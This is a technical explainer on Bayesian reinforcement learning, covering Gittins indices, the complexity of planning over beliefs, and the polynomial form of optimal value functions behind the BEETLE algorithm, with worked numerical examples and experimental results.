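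For arms with finitely many states, Scully and Terenin report an algorithm that computes the indices in time that grows more slowly than the cube of the number of states. A success-or-failure arm has infinitely many possible pairs of success and failure counts, so programs truncate the calculation. The clinical-trials paper's table for a discount factor of 0.99 stops after 750 plays, when a reward has about 0.05% of its original weight. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) provides open-source software for success-or-failure and normally distributed rewards, and argues that computation is no longer an obstacle in these common cases.

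### When the other options do not stay frozen

The casino argument fails if an arm can change while the agent plays another one, and a deadline is enough to cause this. In the one-armed bandit, the break-even payment for the unknown arm fell from 13/22 with three steps left to 5/9 with two and 1/2 with one, even though the belief about the arm was the same. The fee for an unplayed arm would therefore depend on when the agent returned to it.

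Correlated arms cause a different problem, because playing one changes the agent's belief about the others. Suppose one of ten arms pays 1 every time and the rest pay nothing, while an eleventh arm pays nothing but shows which arm pays. Considered alone, the eleventh arm has an index of 0, so an agent following the indices ignores it and tries the others one by one. At a discount factor of 0.95, its expected total is 16.05. An agent that plays the eleventh arm first gets 0.95 × 20 = 19. Scully and Terenin note that correlations completely invalidate the argument for optimality, but they still recommend the index as a heuristic for finding the maximum of an unknown function, where it has matched or beaten most competing methods in experiments.

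When switching arms has a cost, the best choice also depends on which arm the agent played last. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing, arm B gives 0.9 on every play, each switch costs 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent already on A should collect the 1 before moving to B, for a total of 17.625, against 17.5 for moving at once. An agent already on B should stay there, for a total of 18, against 17.125 for visiting A first. The arms are in the same states in both cases, so a single number for each arm, computed from its state alone, cannot give both answers.

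In a general MDP, an action changes the state of the environment, and with it the agent's options. The process with two states and two actions that Duff and Barto used to illustrate hyperstates is an example. If action 1 takes the agent from state 1 to state 2, the agent can't choose action 2 in state 1 until it gets back, and how long that takes depends on what it does in state 2. Meanwhile it learns about state 2, which changes the value of both actions in state 1, including the one it didn't choose, since either may lead to state 2 again.

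A small step toward a general MDP makes the problem much harder. Suppose the agent in Pandora's problem may take a box without opening it. For box 1, the agent should do this if its alternative is worth less than 2, pay to look first if the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, and leave the box alone if it is worth more than 12. The best way to use one box now depends on what is in the others. Scully and Terenin report that this version is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one.

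### How hard planning over beliefs is

The basic results on the difficulty of planning come from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. They proved that planning in a known MDP is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. They also proved that planning in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PSPACE-complete problems.

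The result concerns the yes-or-no question of whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given threshold. Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, note that it assumes the horizon is written in unary notation, in which 1,000 takes up 1,000 symbols instead of four digits. They know of no answer for binary notation. They add that Madani, Hanks and Condon showed the question to be undecidable for an infinite horizon, even with discounting, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. With discounting, a planner can still get as close as it likes to the optimal value, given enough time, because it can ignore rewards far enough in the future.

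Later work examined what makes the general problem hard. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, published in 2000, classified problems by how much of the state the agent sees, how compactly the input describes the system, what type of policy the agent may use and how many actions there are relative to states. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* limits a POMDP agent to policies with short descriptions. Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, a class contained in PSPACE, but still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

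These results don't automatically apply to Bayesian reinforcement learning, because a Bayes-adaptive MDP is a special kind of POMDP, and a special case can be easier than the general one. For example, the bandit with independent arms is also a special kind of POMDP, and Gittins indices solve it efficiently.

Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, proved that finite-horizon planning remains PSPACE-complete when the agent has a finite list of candidate MDPs and a prior over the list. This problem is no harder than the general one because it is a special case. To show that it is no easier, they started from a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard, in which an agent can ask a limited number of questions, each with several possible answers, and earns a reward for identifying which of several possible worlds is real. They turned each possible world into a candidate MDP, each question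 into an action and each answer into a visible next state. A fast planner for the resulting problem would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

One application was the conservation of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four management actions. The problem had only two visible states and four candidate models, but an exact method designed to exploit the visible states took 107 seconds to plan five steps ahead, and its solution had 2,052 linear pieces. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (2017) reports very slow convergence on all but trivial problems of this kind.

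The proof does not settle whether planning is hard with independent Dirichlet priors. It uses a list of models chosen so that one observation can rule out several of them and change the predictions for many actions at once. Independent Dirichlet priors rule out no outcome, and an observation changes the predictions for only one state-action pair. If the numbers of states and actions are fixed, the number of count tables grows polynomially with the horizon, so enumeration takes polynomial time. A proof of hardness for Dirichlet priors would therefore have to let the number of states or actions grow.

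### When uncertainty runs out early

When the true model is one of a finite list, some problems are easier because the agent soon knows which one it is. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) measures how soon with the "information horizon". For a given policy, this is the first step by which the agent is certain of the true model, whatever has happened, and for the whole problem it is the largest such number over all policies.

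After that step, only ordinary planning remains, so the planner can solve each candidate MDP separately, use the results as the values at the information horizon, and work backward over hyperstates from there. With 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, it computes values over hyperstates for about 10 steps instead of 1,000. It still has to cover every hyperstate at each of those steps, so Arumugam and Singh call the method computationally intractable as an exact method. They also assume that the true model is among the candidates and that the planner rounds beliefs to a finite set.

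The definition of the information horizon is strict because it requires certainty even under the worst policy. The horizon is infinite in Edward Silver's mouse game, where both mice can stay or cross from either cage, so no finite series of observations makes Ray certain which mouse he has. It is also infinite if even one policy can avoid the informative actions.

Arumugam and Singh therefore propose merging similar beliefs, including treating near-certainty as certainty. If each belief is within a distance δ of the one that replaces it, the error in the value at step h of an H-step problem is at most 2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1). With 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound at the first step is 760δ. Guaranteeing an error below 1, out of a maximum total reward of 20, requires δ to be less than about 0.0013. A grid this fine is practical for two or three candidate models, but its size grows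 exponentially with the number of candidates.

### Planning on the mean model

The oldest way to avoid the heavy computation was the mean-model shortcut of Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller. They warned in 1965 that an agent using it may never try a good policy that looks bad at the start.

An agent that plans with the mean model can lose a lot of reward. Suppose a machine's current setting yields 0.5 at every step, while a new setting yields 1 at every step with probability 0.4 and otherwise always yields 0. In the mean model the new setting yields 0.4 per step, so the agent never tries it and collects a total of 10 at a discount factor of 0.95. Trying the new setting once would reveal its value and raise the expected total to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 13.7. The trial is worthwhile whenever the probability that the new setting is good exceeds 1/21, but an agent using the mean model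 tries it only if that probability exceeds 1/2.

Duff and Barto connect this failure with what control engineers call identifiability. A controller that treats its estimates as the truth may keep choosing actions whose results don't distinguish the true parameters from false ones.

Duff and Barto also describe a compromise. The agent plans over hyperstates for as many steps as computation allows, uses the mean model to estimate the value of the remaining steps, takes the first action and plans again. In the machine example, looking one step ahead is enough to find the better plan. The method fails when collecting useful information takes more steps than the agent looks ahead, as in Silver's game, where the option of a second look had no value but the option of a third did.

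### Local bandits

Duff and Barto proposed using Gittins indices in a general MDP by treating the agent's current state as a bandit, with each available action as an arm. To play an arm, the agent takes the action and then follows the best policy for the mean model until it returns to the starting state. The reward for the play is everything the agent collects on the way. Because every play starts and ends in the same state, the problem no longer depends on the environment's state, only on the belief about the action.

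In the two-state process with uniform beliefs, action 1 keeps the agent in state 1 half the time, which counts as a trip of one step. The rest of the time the agent moves to state 2, where the mean model gives it a 1/2 chance of returning at each step, so these trips average three steps. The index handles trips of different lengths by dividing discounted reward by discounted time. At each step, the agent computes an index for every action in its current state, takes the action with the highest index, updates its counts and builds a new bandit for the state it reaches.

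Unlike mean-model planning, this gives the agent a reason to try an uncertain action, because a good result would make the action worth repeating on later visits. But the local bandit is only an approximation. It holds the policy for the rest of the trip fixed, so the index leaves out what the agent could learn and use along the way. Trips that start with different actions can also pass through the same states, so the arms are correlated. Duff and Barto note that the local model gives no value to information gained in a state the agent never revisits. They published the algorithm in 1996 without experiments, writing that simulations were under way, so the paper does not show how much these faults matter in practice.

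### Duff's thesis

Michael Duff continued this work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His doctoral thesis on computational procedures, *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), gave the problem its present name, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

Duff also looked for policies that do not need a separate entry for every hyperstate. According to Arumugam and Singh, he represented policies in 2001 as stochastic finite-state automata, controllers with a fixed number of memory states that move between them at random. This approach drew on structural similarities between Bayes-adaptive MDPs and POMDPs.

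## 2006: the optimal value function as a set of polynomials

Exact planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP still required working through hyperstates one by one and starting again for each new prior, except in bandits with independent arms. In *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) proved that the expected reward of each possible plan is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities. With a finite number of steps left, the agent can find the optimal value by averaging each polynomial over its current belief and taking the largest average. The polynomials do not depend on the prior, so the same set works for any belief.

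### The unknown probabilities as a hidden state

The proof treats the MDP with unknown probabilities as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), as Duff had done. Here θ(s, a, s′) is the unknown probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and θ is the set of all these probabilities. The state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ), and its actions are those of the MDP. Each action changes s according to these probabilities and leaves θ unchanged. The agent sees the new state s′ exactly but never sees θ. The reward r(s, a, s′) depends only on the action and the visible states.

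The hidden part of this state is continuous. Even a single unknown success rate can be any number from 0 to 1, so the agent can't store its belief as a list with one entry for each hidden state.

If θ could drift, old observations would become less relevant, and adding 1 to a Dirichlet count would no longer be the correct update. Poupart and colleagues left changing environments for later work.

### Values that are linear in the belief

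Consider again the choice between a sure payment of 0.55 per step and an unknown action that pays 1 with probability θ, with two steps left and no discounting. Suppose for now that θ is either 0.2 or 0.9, and let w be the agent's probability that it is 0.9. Three plans matter:

- Taking the sure payment twice earns 1.10.
- Trying the unknown action twice earns 2θ, which averages 0.4 + 1.4w.
- Trying it once, then repeating it after a success and switching to the sure payment after a failure, earns 0.68 if θ is 0.2 and 1.765 if θ is 0.9. The average is 0.68 + 1.085w.

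Each plan's value is a straight line in w, and the agent should choose the plan whose line is highest at its current belief. The best plan is the sure payment when w is below 0.387, the adaptive plan when w is between 0.387 and 0.889, and taking the unknown action twice when w is above 0.889. The optimal value function is the upper envelope of the three lines.

Silver had found straight pieces like these in 1963 for a finite list of candidate models. Poupart and colleagues credit Smallwood and Sondik with proving in 1973 that the optimal value of a POMDP with discrete states is an upper envelope of this kind. In such a POMDP, an α-vector lists one plan's expected total reward from each hidden state, as the pair (0.68, 1.765) does for the adaptive plan.

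When θ is continuous, a function takes the place of the list. An α-function, αₛ(θ), gives the expected total reward of one fixed conditional plan that starts in state s, if the true probabilities are θ. The plan is conditional because it can prescribe different actions after different observations. Since the agent doesn't know θ, it averages the function over its belief b:

αₛ(b) = ∫ b(θ) αₛ(θ) dθ.

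The optimal value V(s, b) is the largest of these averages over all available plans.

The average is linear in b, even if αₛ is a curved function of θ. If a belief is an equal mixture of two others, the value of a fixed plan under that belief is halfway between its values under the other two. The optimal value under the mixture can be lower than halfway between the optimal values under the other two, because those two beliefs may have different best plans.

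For example, the uniform belief is an equal mixture of Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), the beliefs after one success and after one failure. With two steps left, the optimal value is 1.108 under the uniform belief, 1.35 under Beta(2, 1) and 1.10 under Beta(1, 2). The last two values average 1.225, so the agent's expected total would rise by 0.117 if someone else tested the unknown action once and told the agent the result before it started. Information that uses up none of the agent's steps can never lower its optimal expected total, because the agent could ignore it.

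*Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* (Porta, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) credits Duff's 2002 thesis with showing that the optimal value is an upper envelope when the unknowns are transition probabilities. The paper proves a similar result for robots with a continuous position. In that case, the α-functions are sums of Gaussian curves if the robot's models are too. For unknown transition probabilities, nobody had identified a family of functions that would contain the α-functions at every step as a planner works backward. Poupart and colleagues needed such a family for values, as Bellman and Kalaba had for beliefs.

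### Working back one step

A backup computes the α-functions for k + 1 steps left from those for k steps left. The Bellman equation for the optimal value with k + 1 steps left is

V(k+1, s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(k, s′, b′) ],

where the sum is over next states s′. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the average of θ(s, a, s′) under the current belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the move to s′. By Bayes' rule,

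b′(θ) = b(θ) θ(s, a, s′) / P(s′ | s, b, a).

V(k, s′, b′) is the largest average of any α-function under b′. As in Silver's proof, the denominator from Bayes' rule cancels. Here the denominator is P(s′ | s, b, a), and the Bellman equation multiplies the value after each move by that same probability. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues write this out line by line.

Suppose the planner fixes an action a and chooses one k-step α-function, α^(s′), for each possible next state. After the cancellation, the value of this combination is the average under b of a new function:

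α_new(θ) = Σ θ(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ α^(s′)(θ) ].

This is the value of taking action a first and then following the plan chosen for whichever state comes next. It no longer depends on the belief b. There are finitely many actions and finitely many ways to assign old plans to next states, so the new set of α-functions is finite too. At any belief, the function with the largest average under that belief gives the optimal value.

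### Why every α-function is a polynomial

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every plan earns zero, which is a polynomial.

Now suppose that all α-functions with k steps left are polynomials in the unknown probabilities. Each term is a number times powers of those probabilities, such as 0.9 θ(1, 1, 2)² θ(2, 1, 1). The backup multiplies each term by γ and by one more probability, θ(s, a, s′), which raises one exponent by one. It also turns the constant reward into a constant times θ(s, a, s′). Adding the results for all next states gives another polynomial, so the claim also holds for k + 1 steps. With k steps left, the exponents in each term add up to at most k.

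The same result follows, again without using the prior, from listing the histories that a fixed plan can produce. If θ is known, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so a transition that occurs three times contributes its probability cubed. The plan's value is the sum, over all histories, of this product times that history's total discounted reward.

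Dirichlet densities resemble the terms of an α-function. Observing a transition raises the exponent of its probability in the density by one, and a backup does the same in a term of an α-function. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore restate the theorem with every α-function written as a weighted sum of products of Dirichlet densities, without the constants that make the densities integrate to one.

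### The sure action and the unknown action

To apply the theorem to the example, let the visible state record whether the latest try succeeded. With one step left, the α-functions are 0.55 for the sure action and θ for the unknown one. With two steps left, there are six plans.

| First action | Second action | α(θ) | Average under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | 1.10 | 1.100 |
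| Sure | Try | 0.55 + θ | 1.050 |
| Try | Sure | 0.55 + θ | 1.050 |
| Try | Try | 2θ | 1.000 |
| Try | Try after a success, sure after a failure | 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ² | 1.108 |
| Try | Sure after a success, try after a failure | 2.55θ − θ² | 0.942 |

The fifth function comes from the backup. A success has probability θ, pays 1 and leads to another try worth θ. A failure has probability 1 − θ and leads to the sure payment. The value is therefore

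θ(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)(0.55) = 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ².

Under a uniform prior, θ averages 1/2 and θ² averages 1/3, so this plan is worth 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.333 = 1.108. It is the best of the six plans, which matches the result of the look-ahead calculation.

The squared term accounts for the benefit of learning. The mean model replaces θ with 1/2, which makes θ² equal to 1/4 and the whole plan worth 1.025, less than the 1.10 from taking the sure payment twice. The true average of θ² is higher by 1/12, the variance of θ, which raises the plan's value to 1.108. If the agent were certain that θ was 1/2, the variance would be zero and the agent would be right to take the sure payment.

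The planner can drop all but three of the functions without changing the optimal value. The function 0.55 + θ is always halfway between 1.10 and 2θ, so its average under any belief can't exceed both of theirs. The last plan in the table, which abandons the unknown action when it works and repeats it when it fails, also never beats both constant plans.

The adaptive plan is never strictly the best one for a known θ. If θ is below 0.55, taking the sure payment twice is better, and if θ is between 0.55 and 1, trying twice is better. The adaptive plan is useful only to an agent that doesn't know which case it is in. The planner must therefore average each polynomial over the belief and then choose the largest average. Choosing the largest polynomial at each θ and then averaging gives 1.3025, the expected total for an agent that learns θ before it starts. In slides for a talk on the theorem, Poupart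 and colleagues write the maximum inside the average, apparently as shorthand, but the paper's derivation averages first.

With three steps left, the best plan under a uniform prior is to try the unknown action, follow the two-step adaptive plan after a success, and take the sure payment twice after a failure. Its α-function is

θ(1 + 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ²) + (1 − θ)(1.10) = 1.10 + 0.45θ + 0.45θ² + θ³.

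The extra backup raises the highest exponent from two to three. The average of θ³ is 1/4, so the plan is worth 1.725, compared with 1.65 for three sure payments.

### Computing the averages from counts

With Beta or Dirichlet beliefs, a planner can average these polynomials without numerical integration. If the belief is Beta(u, v), the average of θ^i (1 − θ)^j is

[u(u+1)…(u+i−1) × v(v+1)…(v+j−1)] / [(u+v)(u+v+1)…(u+v+i+j−1)].

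For θ² under a uniform prior, u = v = 1, i = 2 and j = 0, so the average is (1 × 2)/(2 × 3) = 1/3. The agent assigns the same probability to two successes in a row, because it gives the first success a probability of 1/2 and, after raising its success count, gives the second 2/3. In general, the average of a term is the probability of one particular sequence of outcomes when the agent updates its counts after each outcome.

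The Dirichlet formula follows the same pattern. Each outcome contributes a rising product to the numerator, starting at that outcome's count, and the denominator is a rising product starting at the total count. If the beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent, the planner computes the average for each pair and multiplies the results.

The three useful polynomials with two steps left then give the best plan for any prior.

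| Belief about θ | Sure twice | Adaptive plan | Try twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 3) | 1.100 | 0.763 | 0.500 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.100 | 1.108 | 1.000 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 1.100 | 1.350 | 1.333 |
| Beta(5, 1) | 1.100 | 1.639 | 1.667 |
| 0.2 or 0.9, equally likely | 1.100 | 1.223 | 1.100 |

Under Beta(5, 1), the agent is so confident in the unknown action that one failure should not make it switch. The belief in the last row is not a Beta distribution, but the same polynomials apply. The mean of θ in that row is 0.55, so the two actions are equal under the mean model, but trying the unknown action first and then adapting is worth 0.123 more than either constant plan.

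In an MDP with several states, the polynomials have more than one variable. Suppose that, in Duff and Barto's process with two states and two actions, the agent earns 1 each time a step ends in state 2. It starts in state 1, has two steps left and plans to take action 1 both times. Let x be the probability that action 1 moves it from state 1 to state 2, and y the probability that action 1 keeps it in state 2. The plan's value is

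x(1 + y) + (1 − x)x = 2x + xy − x².

With independent uniform beliefs, xy averages 1/4 and x² averages 1/3, so the plan is worth 11/12, or 0.917. The mean model predicts 1, which is too high because it doesn't account for what a failed first move implies about x. If the agent is still in state 1 after the first step, x is probably low, and the next move depends on x again.

### Unknown rewards

The derivation assumes that the agent knows the reward for each transition. Poupart and colleagues argue that this is not a real restriction if the reward can take only a finite number of values. The planner can treat the reward as part of the next state, so that an action leads to a pair (s′, r) with an unknown probability. The agent observes both and learns the probabilities of rewards in the same way as those of states. The example with the unknown action already works like this, since its outcomes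 are a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.

Suppose an online shop earns a profit of $0, $5 or $20 after a suggestion, with probabilities that depend on the customer's state, the suggestion and what the customer does next. Each combination gets its own Dirichlet distribution with three counts. A backup now multiplies each term by two unknown probabilities, one for the next state and one for the profit. It can therefore raise two exponents instead of one, but the α-functions are still polynomials.

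For rewards on a continuous scale, Poupart and colleagues suggest dividing the range finely enough to get the accuracy needed. But more divisions mean more terms, and a Dirichlet distribution doesn't account for which values are close together. If it has separate counts for profits of $4.90, $5.00 and $20.00, observing a profit of $4.90 doesn't make $5.00 any more likely relative to $20.00.

### What "analytic" means

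The "analytic solution" in the paper's title is an exact form for the optimal value with any finite number of steps left. It doesn't give the best action directly from the agent's counts, so a planner still has to generate the polynomials by repeated backups, average them over the current belief and compare the results. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that this approach can produce an exact finite-horizon solution, using an enumeration method like one Monahan developed for POMDPs.

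For a single prior, computing the full set of polynomials can take much more work than the older recursion. With five steps left, the recursion W(n, α, β) for the one-armed bandit computes values for only 35 combinations of steps left and counts. Without pruning, the number of plans grows from 2 with one step left to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 with five. The recursion takes less work because it finds the best action only for the counts reachable from that prior, while the full set of polynomials has to cover every possible belief.

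A planner can reuse the polynomials. After finding the best plan for one belief, it stores that plan's α-function. The agent could follow the same plan under any other belief, so averaging the function over that belief gives an achievable value, which is a lower bound on the optimal value. A table of values at selected hyperstates does not by itself provide a bound for other hyperstates. Poupart and colleagues say that earlier Bayesian algorithms scaled poorly partly because they lacked a convenient form for the value function.

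### Planning without a last step

If rewards are discounted and the process never ends, there is no last backup. Porta and colleagues proved that each backup shrinks the largest difference between two value functions to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single limit, the optimal value function for an infinite horizon.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a starting guess of zero is too low by at most 20. After 30 backups, the error is at most 20 × 0.95³⁰, or about 4.3. Porta and colleagues also proved that a backup preserves order: if one value function is at least as high as another everywhere, it remains so after both are backed up. Because rewards are never negative here, the estimates rise from zero toward the limit without overshooting it.

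The limit is still convex in the belief, but it can require infinitely many α-functions, and these need not be polynomials. Suppose the agent plays the unknown action until its first failure and then takes the sure 0.55 forever, which is worth 0.55/(1 − 0.95) = 11 from that point on. The α-function of this plan satisfies

α(θ) = θ[1 + 0.95 α(θ)] + (1 − θ)(0.95 × 11),

which gives

α(θ) = (10.45 − 9.45θ)/(1 − 0.95θ).

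This is a ratio of two polynomials. Its average under a uniform prior is 11.53, compared with 11 for taking the sure payment from the start. If the agent counts only the first n steps of the plan, the value is a polynomial with exponents of at most n, and it falls short of the full value by at most 20 × 0.95^n. The 2006 proof by induction covers any finite number of backups, but not the limit.

### How the expressions grow

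Each backup adds up one polynomial for every possible next state, so it can multiply the number of terms by the number of states. Poupart and colleagues ran 30 backups on a test problem with five states. Exact backups could produce about 5³⁰ terms, or roughly 10²¹, in a single α-function.

That figure is the number of terms before the planner combines those with the same exponents. With d free unknown probabilities, a polynomial whose exponents add up to at most n has at most C(n + d, d) distinct terms. If the agent knows nothing about the transitions in the five-state problem, there are 40 free probabilities, and the limit after 30 backups is still about 5.5 × 10¹⁹. If a single unknown probability governs all the transitions, the limit is 31. Parameter tying can therefore keep each polynomial to a manageable size.

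The number of α-functions grows even faster. If each next state has M functions, the planner can choose any of them after each possible move, so a backup can produce up to |A| × M^|S| functions for each starting state, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and five states, this gives 2 functions with one step left, 64 with two and about 2.1 billion with three. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes the same problem in ordinary POMDPs. In the worst case, exact planning takes time that is doubly exponential in the horizon, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

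In the example with the sure and unknown actions, pruning to the three useful functions with two steps left reduces the candidates with three steps left from 42 to 12. Pineau and colleagues report that, with good pruning, the number of α-vectors in ordinary POMDPs often seems to grow only exponentially. But pruning itself takes a lot of computation. To check one α-vector, a planner solves a linear program, a type of optimization problem, with one variable for each hidden state. When θ is continuous, there are infinitely many hidden states, so the planner has to compare polynomials over a continuous range of probabilities instead.

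Poupart and colleagues therefore used approximations in BEETLE, the algorithm they based on the theorem. It runs backups only at a sample of beliefs and replaces each long polynomial with a shorter one. Even so, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review of the field, describes BEETLE as computationally intensive.

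## 2006 to 2011: the BEETLE algorithm, its results and extensions

Poupart and colleagues based the BEETLE algorithm (Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning) on their theorem. It limits the number of polynomials by planning for only a sample of hyperstates, and limits their length by approximating each one using the same short list of terms.

### Backups at sampled hyperstates

BEETLE first simulates several runs of a random or default policy and collects the hyperstates they reach. It then does backups only at those hyperstates. The approach extends Perseus, a 2005 algorithm by Spaan and Vlassis that plans at sampled beliefs in ordinary POMDPs.

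To back up one hyperstate, BEETLE first takes each pair of action and next state, adds one to the matching count, and finds the stored α-function with the highest average under the new counts. It then uses these averages to pick the best action. Finally, it combines the functions it found for that action into one new α-function, using the same formula as the exact method.

For example, an agent with two steps left might choose at each step between a sure payment of 0.55 and an unknown action with success probability θ, with the uniform belief among the sampled hyperstates. If the agent tries the unknown action and succeeds, the best function for the last step is θ, which then averages 2/3. If it fails, the best function is the constant 0.55. Trying the unknown action first is therefore best, and BEETLE's backup at the uniform belief yields the single function 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ², whereas an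 exact backup would yield all six possible functions. BEETLE adds at most one function for each sampled hyperstate, however many an exact backup would produce.

### Shortening the polynomials

The polynomials still grow longer with each backup despite the sampling, so BEETLE replaces each new polynomial with the closest weighted sum of a fixed set of basis functions. It uses the densities of sampled beliefs as basis functions because Dirichlet densities and α-functions consist of the same kinds of terms.

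Suppose the basis comes from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 1), whose densities are 1 and 2θ. BEETLE would leave out Beta(1, 2) because its density, 2 − 2θ, is a combination of the other two. By squared error, the closest straight line to θ² between 0 and 1 is θ − 1/6, so the function 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ² becomes 0.383 + 1.45θ.

Under a uniform belief, the line averages 1.108, which is still the correct value of the plan. But the average of a straight line depends only on the mean of θ, so the plan also appears to be worth 1.108 to an agent that is certain θ is 1/2. That agent would earn only 1.025 from it and should take the sure payment twice, for 1.10. The projection removed the squared term, which represented the value of learning. Unlike an exact α-function, a projected one can overstate what the agent can achieve.

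A third basis function, the density 3θ² of Beta(3, 1), would make this projection exact. In their tests, Poupart and colleagues used 2,000 sampled beliefs, 200 basis functions and 30 backups. After 30 backups, a polynomial can have up to 31 terms with one unknown probability, 496 with two, about 49 million with eight and 5.5 × 10¹⁹ with 40. So 200 basis functions can represent the polynomials well with one or two unknowns, but with 40 they span only a tiny part of the possible polynomials.

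A fixed basis also makes backups fast. A backup always multiplies a basis function by one of the unknown probabilities, so BEETLE can compute the projected results once, before planning. In the example, multiplying 1 by θ gives half of 2θ, and multiplying 2θ by θ gives 2θ², which projects to 2θ − 1/3. The coefficients of these two results form a two-by-two matrix, which is all the planner needs to account for a success. With 200 basis functions, BEETLE stores a 200-by-200 matrix for each combination of state, action and next state, and every later backup only requires multiplying and adding matrices.

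Poupart and colleagues give two ways to measure the error of a projection. The first weights errors equally at every value of θ and is faster to compute. The second counts errors only at the sampled beliefs, so it may fit better at the beliefs the agent is likely to hold, if the sample is good. The running times they report are for the first measure.

### Planning in advance

BEETLE plans before the agent starts. At run time the agent adds one to a count after each step, averages each stored α-function under its current belief, and takes the action attached to the highest average. In the tests, choosing an action took less than 0.3 seconds. Poupart and colleagues argue that a robot or an elevator controller can wait a few hours for a computer in the lab to finish planning, but must often act within a fraction of a second.

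The stored policy never changes, but the agent still learns while it acts, because the policy's choice of action depends on both the state and the belief, and the belief changes at every step.

A policy planned in advance has to cover every belief the agent might come to hold, while an agent that plans as it goes along only has to deal with its current belief. In the slides for their talk, Poupart and colleagues list as a disadvantage that BEETLE's policy may be poor at some beliefs.

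### Fewer unknowns

Poupart and colleagues argue that people rarely know nothing about the environment they face. A robot's designer usually knows what each movement should do and is unsure only how often it fails. If the failure probability is the same everywhere, a single unknown can replace a table of unknowns. This is called parameter tying, and Edward Silver had wanted it in 1963 for similar rows of a transition matrix.

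Tying parameters shortens the polynomials and lets the agent learn about every state from every step. Suppose the agent has taken 100 steps and a movement fails 20% of the time. If there is one shared failure probability, the agent can estimate it from all 100 observations, with a standard error of about 0.04. If the agent must learn a separate probability for each of ten state-action pairs, it has about ten observations of each, and the standard error is about 0.13.

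### The chain

The first test problem is a chain of five states, which earlier researchers had used to test exploration. Action *a* moves the agent one state forward and gives no reward, except in state 5, where the agent stays and receives a reward of 10. Action *b* returns the agent to state 1 and gives a reward of 2. With probability 0.2 the agent "slips", and its action has the effect of the other action.

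The best policy is always to choose *a*. In the long run, this earns an average of 0.2 × 2 per step from slips and 0.8⁵ × 10 per step from state 5, or 3,677 per 1,000 steps. The problem is hard for a learning agent because *b* gives a reward immediately, while *a* gives one only after four moves forward in a row. Always choosing *b* earns 1,603 per 1,000 steps. Choosing *b* only in the first three states earns about 1,760, and choosing it only in state 1 earns about 3,050.

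The chain has three versions. In the first, the agent knows everything except the slip probability. In the second, each action has its own unknown slip probability. In the third, any action might lead from any state to any other, so there are ten unknown distributions with four free probabilities each, 40 in all.

### The handwashing assistant

The second problem is a simplified version of a real system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The task has nine steps, such as turning on the water and using soap. At each step, the system either stays silent or gives a spoken prompt. The user may do the best next thing, do the second-best thing where there is one, do nothing, or go backward, for example by putting soap on hands that are already clean.

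Users differ in how much help they need, and the system can learn this only by working with them. Exploring can frustrate users, because it sometimes means giving them the wrong prompts. The problem has three versions, with 4, 8 and 270 unknown probabilities. In the first, the user's behavior does not depend on the step or the prompt. In the second, it depends on whether the system gives a prompt. In the third, the dynamics are completely unknown, and the system has six actions instead of two.

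### Results

Poupart and colleagues compared BEETLE with an agent that acts on the mean model. Each score is the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs that began with uniform priors. The last column shows what an agent would earn if it knew the true probabilities.

| Problem | Unknown probabilities | Mean model | BEETLE | Known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3,642 | 3,650 | 3,677 |
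| Chain | 2 | 3,257 | 3,648 | 3,677 |
| Chain | 40 | 3,078 | 1,754 | 3,677 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1,133 | 1,146 | 1,153 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 991 | 1,082 | 1,153 |
| Handwashing | 270 | 297 | 385 | 1,083 |

The chain with one unknown doesn't test exploration, because the agent sees whether it slipped after either action, and a slip under *b* is as informative as a slip under *a*. As in Berry's trial of two treatments, the agent has no reason to choose an action to gain information. Poupart and colleagues say that acting on the mean model is provably optimal in this version.

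With two unknowns, the actions no longer provide the same information. A few early slips can make *a* look worse than *b*, and an agent that then chooses only *b* learns nothing more about *a*. BEETLE accounts for this when planning and closes 93% of the gap between the mean model and the known optimum. In handwashing, it closes 56% of the gap with eight unknowns and 11% with 270.

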